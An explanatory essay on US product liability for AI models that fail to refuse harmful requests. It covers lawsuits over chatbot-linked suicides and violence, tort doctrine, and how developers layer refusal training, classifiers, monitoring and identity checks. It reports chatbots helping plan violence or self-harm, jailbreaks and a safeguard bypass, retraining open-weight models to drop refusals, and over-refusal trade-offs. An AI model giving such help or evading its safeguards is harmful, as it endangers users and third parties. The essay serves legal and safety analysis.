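# When an AI model that fails to refuse a harmful request counts as a defective product

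## Failing to refuse, and what the law calls a defect

Product liability law holds sellers responsible for injuries caused by defects in their products. It developed around goods such as cars, drugs and power tools. In the last few years, American courts have begun to consider whether it also covers general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which respond to requests on almost any subject. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, wholly or in part, because the result could cause harm. A missed refusal occurs when a model carries out a harmful request that its developer meant it to refuse, or that a careful developer would have made it refuse.

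OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, in 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* uses shoplifting as an example. A model should not list effective methods for a user who asks for shoplifting tips, but it should list them for a shopkeeper who asks which methods to look out for. Telling the shopkeeper "I can't help with that" counts as a bad response. OpenAI conceded that a thief could use advice meant for shopkeepers, but called this "an issue of human misuse rather than AI misbehavior", to be handled under its usage policies and perhaps by action against the user's account.

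Suppose the model gives the would-be thief his tips. It is accurate to say that the model worked, because OpenAI built it to follow instructions. The Model Spec leaves every decision that its own rules do not settle to the model's users and the businesses that build on it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends this deference by arguing that if the company trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But it is also accurate to say that the model failed, because OpenAI built it to refuse as well. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduces a version intended to cover "all the reasons we intend for our models to refuse". A crowbar does not raise this difficulty, because nobody designs one to stop working when a burglar uses it.

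Liability depends on whether the injury is attributed to a defect in the product, which makes the maker responsible, or to the user's misuse of a sound product. Shoplifting tips are unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, but suicides have. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was sixteen, sued OpenAI over his death. According to Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, the parents allege that ChatGPT was a defective product and that it advised him on methods and offered to help with a note. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count thirteen new complaints against the company on two days in October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, whose main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety.

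### Four kinds of case

Missed refusals differ in how much the user, or somebody else, did to bring them about.

Sometimes the user asks openly for help with something harmful and the model gives it. In a test published in 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave ten leading chatbots prompts that contained clues to a violent purpose. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses, ASIS International reported. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 percent of the time, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not. The center's slides, which Better Internet for Kids (2026) published, list the kinds of help: where to buy weapons near a given place, which weapons suit mass harm, and the layouts of schools and political offices. The center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, told reporters that the requests "should have prompted an immediate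 and total refusal", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. The scores are a poor guide to the models now on sale. The spread between products matters more to a lawyer than any one score, because it is evidence that a chatbot of that period could refuse most of these requests. But asking for a school map is innocent in itself, and only the rest of the conversation made the request plainly harmful.

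Other requests are disguised or have both good and bad uses, like the shopkeeper's question, which a thief can type word for word. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article that defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, Ramakrishnan imagines a user who discusses with a model how a model might respond to a depressed person. The user truthfully says he is a lawyer researching the subject, but later uses facts from the conversation to end his own life. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer liable without proof of fault, but finds such liability plausible where a model actively encourages a suicidal user to end his life. Pending suits include requests that may have looked ordinary. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT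 designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that kept her alive.

In a jailbreak, the user crafts an input to make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The developer can then argue, as Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful* explains, that the user repurposed the system through elaborate prompting and so got round its safeguards. This defence is weaker if simple prompting was enough. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the attorneys general assert that some of OpenAI's safeguards are easy to circumvent.

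The last kind of case involves an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. Someone retrains the model until it stops refusing, and a different person may later use it to do harm. The original developer has no user account to close or logs to read. Ramakrishnan points out that victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to show that the attacker used a particular open model, whereas access through a developer's own servers can leave a record. The developer can also object that the model had been changed since its release. A plaintiff would reply that the developer knew how easily the safeguards could be removed, but this is more a criticism of the decision to publish the model than of any answer it gave.

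Any of these cases can end in harm to the user or to a third party, someone who was neither the user nor the developer. Raine was a user, as was Zane Shamblin, aged twenty-three, whose parents sued OpenAI in November 2025. Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother was a third party. Ayanian describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg to kill her and then himself. A defendant can respond to a user's claim by arguing that the user chose the product, typed the request and may have seen the warnings, but it can't use these arguments against a third party. American product law nonetheless protected buyers first and bystanders later. California's highest court extended strict liability to bystanders in 1969, in *Elmore v. American Motors*. A change that helps one group can also hurt the other. In an example from Ramakrishnan, a developer who tunes a model so that nobody can use it to start a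 pandemic makes it less useful to honest biologists.

### What an injured person has to prove

A tort is an act or omission, other than a mere breach of contract, that causes harm the law recognises. A tort claim is a suit for compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains that judges made most of American tort law case by case, and that most of it is state law. The rules therefore vary from state to state.

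In negligence, the most general tort, the plaintiff (the person suing) must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by acting carelessly, that she suffered damage, and that the breach caused the damage. To prove causation, she must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated that sort of injury.

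Suppose an attacker plans a shooting with a chatbot's help and wounds a passer-by. The passer-by's injury is beyond dispute, but the developer can contest everything else he must prove. He must persuade the court that the developer owed a duty of care to people its users might hurt, and that it released the model with weaker safeguards than a careful developer would have used. He must also show that better safeguards would have prevented his injury, even though the attacker might have found the same information elsewhere.

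In a strict products liability claim, the plaintiff does not have to prove that the seller was careless. According to the Congressional Research Service, she must prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused her injury. Courts developed the rule for an age of mass production. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Justice Roger Traynor of California wrote that manufacturing processes were "ordinarily either inaccessible to or beyond the ken of the general public". That description fits the training of an AI model fairly well. But courts have not settled whether software is a product, and Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

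### The Restatements and the three kinds of defect

American lawyers look first for the meaning of "defective" in the Restatements, books in which the American Law Institute, a private body of legal scholars, judges and practitioners, sets out the common law as a series of rules. The American Law Institute (2025) writes them mainly for courts and wants them to give the law as it is now, or as a court might properly state it, which leaves room to improve the law as well as describe it. The rules are not themselves law, as Open Casebook's *Restatement (Second) of Torts on Risk-Utility Balancing* explains, though a court can adopt one into the law of its state. Even a rule that a court has not adopted is "highly persuasive", as Balganesh (2022) puts it in *Relying on Restatements*, and courts in every American jurisdiction cite the Restatements.

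Two Restatements matter here, and they disagree. Section 402A of the Second Restatement dates from 1965, and most states adopted it. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a teaching text, reprints the rule. It makes a commercial seller liable for a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer", even if the seller took all possible care. The product must reach the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". If someone had stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model, its developer would surely quote those words. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, whose volume on products appeared in 1998, supersedes § 402A as the Institute's own position. The Institute cannot repeal a rule that a state court has adopted, so both texts remain in use. The Third Restatement divides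 defects into three kinds.

One unit of a product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from the product's intended design, however careful the maker was. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), the driver of a nearly new pickup truck blamed his crash on a failed rear axle assembly, and a jury awarded him $215,380. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury had not been told that it must find a deviation from Ford's specifications. Without that requirement, the court reasoned, jurors could mistake a design flaw for a manufacturing defect, or infer a defect merely because an accident happened.

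A missed refusal fits this category awkwardly. Every user of a given model gets the same parameters, so no individual unit is faulty, yet the answer departs from what the developer intended. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, compares safeguards with airbags. An airbag maker intends the bag to open under set physical conditions, so a bag that does so has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger still gets hurt. The developer of a safeguard intends the safe outcome itself, for instance "filter harmful content", so every miss departs from that intent and could bring liability however good the safeguard was. Geistfeld, who is the reporter for the Institute's project on civil liability for AI, regards that result as a mistake in the Third Restatement's definition.

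A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan, so every unit has it. Under the Third Restatement, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and its omission leaves the product not reasonably safe. Many courts also use a test based on what consumers expect. A complaint that a model refuses too little fits this category better because it concerns how the developer trained and equipped the model. The plaintiff must still identify the flaw in the design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that harms from AI are hard to trace to specific design choices, partly because companies do not fully disclose how they manage risk, and that responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users.

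The third kind of defect is an inadequate instruction or warning. A better warning might have reached a worried parent, or a patient about to change her medicine. It would do little to protect a third party, because only the person planning the harm would read it.

### Why a fixed purpose helps

Products often injure people even when they work as they should. Open Casebook gives the example of Thomas Jenner, whose car crashed into a bicycle shop although nothing suggested a fault in the car. The case is easy to classify because everyone knows what a car is for, and an engineer can check whether the brakes and steering worked. Makers must often guard against foreseeable misuse, meaning uses they did not intend but should have anticipated. A car's purpose limits what its maker has to consider by giving a fair idea of which misuses those are, such as speeding or overloading.

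This advantage holds for an AI model with one job, such as driving a car or diagnosing a disease, but mostly disappears for a general-purpose model. Ramakrishnan argues that the possible misuses of a general-purpose model are so varied that developers find them far harder to foresee, and harder to insure against. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet and empties it. There was nothing wrong with the lessons, and Ramakrishnan expects virtually every court to reject a rule that made the developer liable merely for enabling the theft.

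Some people in the industry go further and would exempt the makers of base models from liability altogether. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, argued in 2024 that liability should attach only to specific applications, a position Ramakrishnan calls indefensible. The online essay *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that the designer should usually bear the cost of misuse, because nobody can get every user to be careful every time and only the designer can prevent misuse in aggregate. This argument is stronger for careless users than for those who mean to do harm, whom the law can also pursue.

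The missing purpose is also less of an excuse when a request is plainly harmful. A developer that trains a model to refuse has to decide what it should refuse, and OpenAI has published its decisions. In 2023, several companies promised the White House that they would test their models for misuse, including whether the models could make weapons easier to develop. A developer with that record can hardly call a request for help with a school shooting unforeseeable. The record helps a plaintiff much less when a thief asks the same question a shopkeeper would, because the developer meant the model to answer that question.

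## How models are made to refuse, and how well it works

No single technique reliably makes a model refuse what its developer wants it to refuse, so the large developers combine several. They train the model to refuse, put separate checks around the finished model and monitor the accounts that use it. Anthropic, which develops Claude, calls this "defense in depth" in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Fable is the publicly available version of Anthropic's most capable model.

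### Training the model

A language model learns from text, so the earliest possible safeguard is to remove dangerous documents before training. The developer runs a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, over the documents and removes those it flags. If the classifier catches every protocol for growing a certain pathogen, the model never learns one and can't recite it, however the user asks.

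Filtering training data suits knowledge that is rare and nearly always dangerous. It can do little about the harms in the pending lawsuits, because a useful model must be trained on information about medicines, firearms and depression. It also withholds the filtered knowledge from everybody, including honest biologists. Developers publish little about how well filtering works. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model) lists deduplication and classification among the company's filtering methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions filtering to reduce personal information. Neither card's description of the training data gives a figure for how much dangerous knowledge was kept out.

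After this first stage, a model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably refuse requests. Developers train it to refuse in a second stage. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model sample requests paired with the responses they want, and adjust its parameters until its own responses resemble the samples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a person or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) lists both methods as ways to align Google's models with its content policies.

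This training gives the model a tendency to refuse harmful requests. The model contains no list of forbidden requests that an engineer could inspect, and the tendency may fail when a request looks unlike the training samples. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards more constructive answers, cites research showing that safety centred on refusal can "remain shallow and brittle", because a model may learn how a refusal sounds without learning to keep harmful content out of its answers.

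Developers respond to brittleness with adversarial training, in which they generate attacks on the model and train it to withstand the ones that work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, OpenAI checked whether Astra had merely memorised the attacks it trained on by taking half of the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests from an automated attacker that had supplied no training data. OpenAI adds that the prompts in those tests were written to defeat its older models, so the older models' scores make them look worse than they were in ordinary use.

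Many current models reason before they answer, writing out intermediate steps known as a chain of thought. Developers can also train this reasoning by showing the model their written policy and having it practise working out what the policy requires in a given case. They hope the model will then handle cases that no training example covered. OpenAI trains its models on many varied examples of how its Model Spec applies. Anthropic trains Claude to act on the values in a document called Claude's constitution.

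Reasoning helps with requests whose meaning depends on context, but only if the context the user gives is true. A model can reason correctly from a user's claim to be a security consultant, but it has no way to check the claim. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more prone than Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify and to cooperate with misuse.

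A model that can only answer or decline will also do badly with a question like the shopkeeper's, where answering may help a thief and declining may insult an honest person. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's alternative, which is to train the model to keep its own output safe rather than to guess the user's intent. During reinforcement learning, unsafe content reduces the model's reward in proportion to its severity. The model is rewarded for helping, either directly or indirectly, such as by pointing the user to a safer way of reaching the same end. The trained model can explain a subject in general terms and leave out the details someone would need to act on it.

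OpenAI tested the method in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5, which had the new training, with the older o3. Safety on dual-use prompts (those with both good and bad uses) improved, helpfulness rose substantially, and the remaining failures were less severe. The controlled experiments are the better evidence because GPT-5 and o3 differ in much besides this training. Severity matters to the liability debate because a lawsuit starts with an injury, and a vaguer answer is less likely to cause one. But partial answers can reveal more than the developer intended, and they make failures harder to count because a grader has to decide how much help is too much. *ALTSTEER* takes a more conservative approach, in which the model still refuses but adds an explanation and a constructive alternative.

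### Checking requests and answers from outside

Even a well-trained model gets some requests wrong, so developers add separate classifiers. One may check the user's request and another the model's answer as it is generated, and either can stop the exchange. Because a classifier does only one job, it can be much smaller than the main model, and the developer can replace it without retraining anything else.

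Anthropic builds its best-known classifiers from a written statement of what is allowed and forbidden in a field such as chemistry. It calls this statement a constitution, as it does the separate document that sets out Claude's values. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured the effect on ordinary users by running the classifiers on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from the company's chat service. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers also needed a moderate amount of extra computing.

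*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer Anthropic system that refuses fewer requests and adds less computing. A probe that needs little computing checks all traffic and sends the suspicious part, about 5.5 percent, to a more careful classifier. For a month from December 1, 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting users, an arrangement called a shadow deployment. The system would have refused 0.05 percent of requests, or one in 2,000, and it added 3.5 percent to the computing bill. Attackers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many different forbidden requests. None they found got answers to all eight test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

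These results are impressive, but each has a limit. The refusal rate covers all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons, so the classifiers would block a virologist's requests far more often than one time in 2,000. The test for attackers was also demanding enough that a technique that worked on four of the eight questions would not have counted as a success, though it might still do harm.

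OpenAI protects Astra with a similar arrangement. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a second model, trained to reason about safety, then checks whether the answer falls into a forbidden category. For the riskier uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until another check clears it. Activation patterns vary between models, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one.

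When the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. This reduces the damage dishonest users can do and still gives honest users an answer, though a worse one. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, cited a footnote in Anthropic's own results for Fable 5.1. It reported that cybersecurity safeguards lowered the score on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, by 5.1 points on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. paddo also noted that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests happened on the fallback model.

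Routing makes most sense where more capable models are more dangerous, as in hacking. It would do very little to protect a user who wants to die, because less capable models can also give dangerous advice about medicines.

### Watching accounts and checking identity

Some misuse is visible only over many exchanges, so developers also monitor accounts. When an account reaches a risk threshold in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, OpenAI's monitoring systems can refer it for closer automated review, and sometimes for human review. The company may then restrict, suspend or ban the account. It can also make its model Astra more cautious, because it trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary for such cases. At that setting, 97.7 percent of Astra's answers in a biology test counted as safe.

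Monitoring often works too late to stop the first harmful answer. OpenAI accepts this for biological weapons, reasoning that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so a single slip matters less. This is a fair argument for pathogens, but it fails for a user who asks about a lethal dose, because one answer may be enough. OpenAI itself calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain".

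A developer can also try to learn a user's age. When OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under eighteen, Astra applies stricter limits on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, and parents get some controls. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of OpenAI's tests for young users. These protections depend on OpenAI getting the user's age right.

The last safeguard gives more freedom to people who prove who they are. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations that want Mythos must apply through a verification programme. OpenAI runs comparable schemes for biologists and computer security specialists.

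In OpenAI's tests, such a check greatly changed how many tasks Astra completed. Security specialists sometimes need to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4 percent of these tasks with ordinary access and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue, the company's access tier for vetted defenders. For simulated attacks on systems whose owners have agreed to them, the completion rate rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. Vetting does not remove every restriction, though. On a separate test of arbitrary cybersecurity requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent even with Daybreak Blue.

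Whether the 2.4 percent reflects over-refusal or an effective safeguard depends entirely on who is asking, and an identity check is the only safeguard here designed to establish that. It can still fail if somebody steals a vetted account or a vetted person goes beyond the approved work. More importantly for most lawsuits, it works only where credentials exist, and no institution certifies that a person asking about firearms is writing a novel.

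### Why fewer misses usually mean more over-refusals

Suppose a classifier scores each request by how dangerous it looks and blocks everything above some threshold. Harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. A thief and a shopkeeper who type the same words get the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

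Because harmful requests are rare, even a classifier with a low false alarm rate can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones will stop 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. To block only about 500 harmless requests, the developer has to cut the false alarm rate to 0.05 percent. This is why Anthropic's researchers put so much work into lowering the false alarm rate by fractions of a percent.

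Adding safeguards stops more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. If two safeguards each miss 5 percent of harmful requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.25 percent get past both. But if each wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless requests, together they block nearly 2 percent. The gain is smaller if the safeguards make the same mistakes, which is why OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

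Anthropic has been unusually open about choosing over-refusals. It sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that only those that look clearly safe get through. For Fable 5, it made this "safety margin" much wider than in any earlier launch. The model came out on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. The company's tests indicated that the bypass was minor, because every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which stops the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but interrupts more harmless coding and debugging than the old one did. By September, Anthropic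 had reduced false alarms on Fable 5.1 to below the level of Fable 5 at launch, though Fable 5.1's safeguards still triggered more readily than those on Opus 5.

Few tests report both misses and over-refusals. OpenAI's system card includes two that do, both in biology. OpenAI ran one on the model alone, without classifiers, and the misses given here are for the requests OpenAI rated severe. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, ran the other with the model's safeguards switched on.

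| Test | Model | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, model alone | GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| OpenAI, model alone | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI, model alone | GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| SecureBio, with safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.8% | 1.0% |
| SecureBio, with safeguards | GPT-6 Astra | 17.1% | 4.7% |

Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI cut over-refusals sharply, and misses went up. Between Sol and Astra, it nearly eliminated misses on severe requests, and over-refusals doubled. SecureBio's results for Sol and Astra moved the same way. Astra still does better than GPT-5.5 on both measures. For a given model and set of safeguards, reducing one kind of error increases the other, but better training can ease this trade-off. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims more broadly that Astra handles unsafe requests better and also refuses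 fewer harmless ones. That may be true across all subjects, but in biology Astra improved on Sol only in handling unsafe requests.

In Anthropic's latest detailed results from its standard tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

The two tests of Astra give very different miss rates, and a plaintiff would quote SecureBio's 17 percent where OpenAI would quote its own 0.2 percent. Part of the gap comes from what each test counts. OpenAI asks whether the answer was safe, so a harmless partial answer passes. SecureBio asks whether the model refused, either outright or by giving an answer without real substance. In its earlier assessment of Sol, SecureBio noted that the answers it does not count as refusals vary a good deal in risk. The two organisations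 also wrote different questions and may draw the line in different places. Neither number therefore measures how often Astra helps people make biological weapons. On SecureBio's questions, OpenAI halved the misses but turned away nearly four more harmless requests in every hundred. A court applying the design-defect tests will have to weigh that trade-off.

### How well safeguards stand up to determined attackers

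A miss rate measures how often a model fails when people ask once, but determined attackers try again. If a model withstands 99.8 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. OpenAI tests for this with automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies over a long conversation. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra did better on this test than earlier models, even though OpenAI had kept these attackers out of its training.

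Another measure of robustness is how long experts take to get past a model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023 and published its first overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. Its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers are professionals, so most users would need much longer, unless somebody had published a working technique.

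Tests from 2026 suggest that the trend has continued. Four private firms attacked Astra, knowing more about its safeguards than any customer does, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and the company added protections against them. One part of that search took an estimated 200,000 hours of graphics processor time. Anthropic had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the end of June and no jailbreak of critical severity in Fable 5.1 by its release in September. Anthropic also reports that testers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation consider its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

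Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks exist for any system built on deep learning. Even when testers find no jailbreak, more skilled testers or a longer search might find one.

Developers do not yet agree on what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic has been drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much skill it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. The Amazon bypass would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same thing. The scale suits cyberattacks, but it could miss other serious harms. A chatbot that helps a teenager plan his suicide would score low on added ability, though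 that would not make the harm any less serious.

### Differences between kinds of harm and between developers

How well safeguards hold up depends heavily on what the user asks for. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK institute, put the time needed to get past them at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Those figures are a year old and come from expert attackers, but developers still put their most elaborate defences where they fear mass casualties, which is the reason for the gap. OpenAI's two-stage misuse monitor covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and the identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic cover the life sciences and cybersecurity.

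The lawsuits mostly concern conversations about suicide or violence, where refusal depends more on the model's own judgement. That judgement is hard because often no single message reveals what the user intends. OpenAI tests for this with conversations in which the danger becomes clear only from the whole exchange. It also gives the model safety signals from a user's other conversations. Astra scored better on these tests and on simulated long conversations about mental health, where OpenAI counts policy violations in every reply, not just the last. Newer models do not always do better. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's results on its standard safety tests, which include tests of users' wellbeing, as mixed compared with those of Mythos 5.

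How well a model is protected depends on the developer as much as on the subject. The UK institute found that protection varies between companies, which fits the wide spread in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test. Davies found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, with differences in capability accounting for about a tenth of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). He credits the improvement in resistance to engineering effort. The time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, and Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before its launch. This helps a plaintiff, since it suggests that a weakly protected model is weak because its developer put less effort into protecting it. Whether the law obliges a developer to match its most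 careful competitor is a question about the standard of care.

The same model can behave differently in different products. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website than in the tests of the model alone, because the website adds safety instructions to every conversation. A business that builds its own chatbot on a model may write different safety instructions or none.

System cards are nearly useless for comparing developers, because each company writes its own test questions and grades the answers against its own policies. OpenAI fills its main benchmark with conversations that its earlier models handled badly, so the error rates are far higher than in normal use. It also warns that scores generally can't be compared even between its own older and newer cards. Anyone who wants to show in court that one model refuses less than another will need results from an outsider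 who has put the same questions to both.

### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards run on the developer's servers. Classifiers, routing, account monitoring and identity checks all depend on the developer seeing the request before the model answers it. None of them applies when someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine. Only the effects of data filtering and refusal training are part of the model itself.

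Refusal training is weaker than filtering in this setting because it works by adjusting the model's parameters, which the new owner can adjust again. Filtering should hold up better in principle, because the owner would have to supply the knowledge the model never acquired. But filtering doesn't prevent harms that rest on ordinary knowledge. For example, an open-weight model that has lost its refusals can discuss methods of suicide as freely as any other topic.

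Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. This is a single ratio for a varied group of models, tested by people whose job is to break them. It does not separate models that an owner has altered from unaltered ones, which would matter to a developer who objects that its model was altered after release. A developer can publish a classifier for others to use with its models, as OpenAI has done with gpt-oss-safeguard, but whoever runs the model decides whether to turn it on.

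## Whether a model's answer is a product or protected speech

Because a model's answer to a harmful request is text, a developer can try to end a defect claim before a court considers how good its safeguards were. The developer can argue that the model is not a product, that a federal statute on online services protects the developer, or that the First Amendment protects the model's answers as speech. Developers usually raise these arguments in a motion to dismiss, a request to throw out the suit at the start. At that stage the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so a ruling for the plaintiff means only that the suit can continue.

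### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading ruling concerns Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters. Sewell Setzer, who was fourteen, killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, she argued that the companies should be strictly liable and that they had been negligent.

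The company replied that its chatbot was a service. Florida's courts follow § 402A, which does not define "product" and gives only physical examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but includes other things, such as electricity, if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Ideas have generally not counted as products under either Restatement. Earlier courts had rejected product liability claims over a violent video game and over *Dungeons & Dragons* books because the alleged harm came from what these works expressed.

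On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in the Middle District of Florida, let the product claims go ahead. She separated the complaints about content, such as sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide, from those about design: the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked ways to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. She treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", in a passage quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Ramakrishnan cites the case as holding that such chatbots are products, which is somewhat broader than what Conway wrote.

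A missed refusal involves both content and design. The injury comes from what the chatbot told the user, but the chatbot said it because a safeguard was missing or too weak. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This reasoning helps plaintiffs a great deal, but it has no obvious limit. For almost any harmful answer, there is some safeguard that would have stopped it, so a lawyer can restate almost any complaint about content as a complaint about design.

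Conway also let the claims against Google continue. Garcia alleged that the model behind the app was first built at Google, and that Google helped integrate its technology into the app. In Florida, a component supplier is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and this made the product defective. The same rule could apply to a developer whose model runs inside another company's chatbot, though selling access to a model might not count as taking a substantial part in the integration.

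### Apps and social media

Courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, but the law firm Morrison Foerster sees *Garcia* as a sign that this is changing. A Missouri appeals court had moved in the same direction two months earlier in *Ameer v. Lyft*. A Lyft driver in the state had died in a carjacking after accepting a ride that someone requested fraudulently and anonymously through the app. The suit alleged that Lyft already verified passengers' identities in other states, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Missouri State Appellate Panel Allows Plaintiff to State a Claim* (2025). The appeals court's opinion, published by Missouri Courts, reinstated three product liability claims and two negligence claims that a trial judge had dismissed. One judge dissented on the product claims.

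The alleged defect in *Ameer* was the lack of a check that would have stopped a criminal from using the software, which is similar in one respect to a model's failure to refuse a harmful request. The case is less useful for chatbots because the claim was not about anything the Lyft app told the killers.

Two California courts treated much the same social media platforms differently in 2023. In the federal litigation, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered the platforms' features separately and held that some were products or parts of products. A state court held that the platforms were not products under California law, but let negligence claims proceed. A jury in the state litigation later found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube when she was young. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in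 Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that Judge Carolyn Kuhl let the verdict stand in June 2026. A plaintiff can therefore win on negligence even if the court holds that the platform is not a product.

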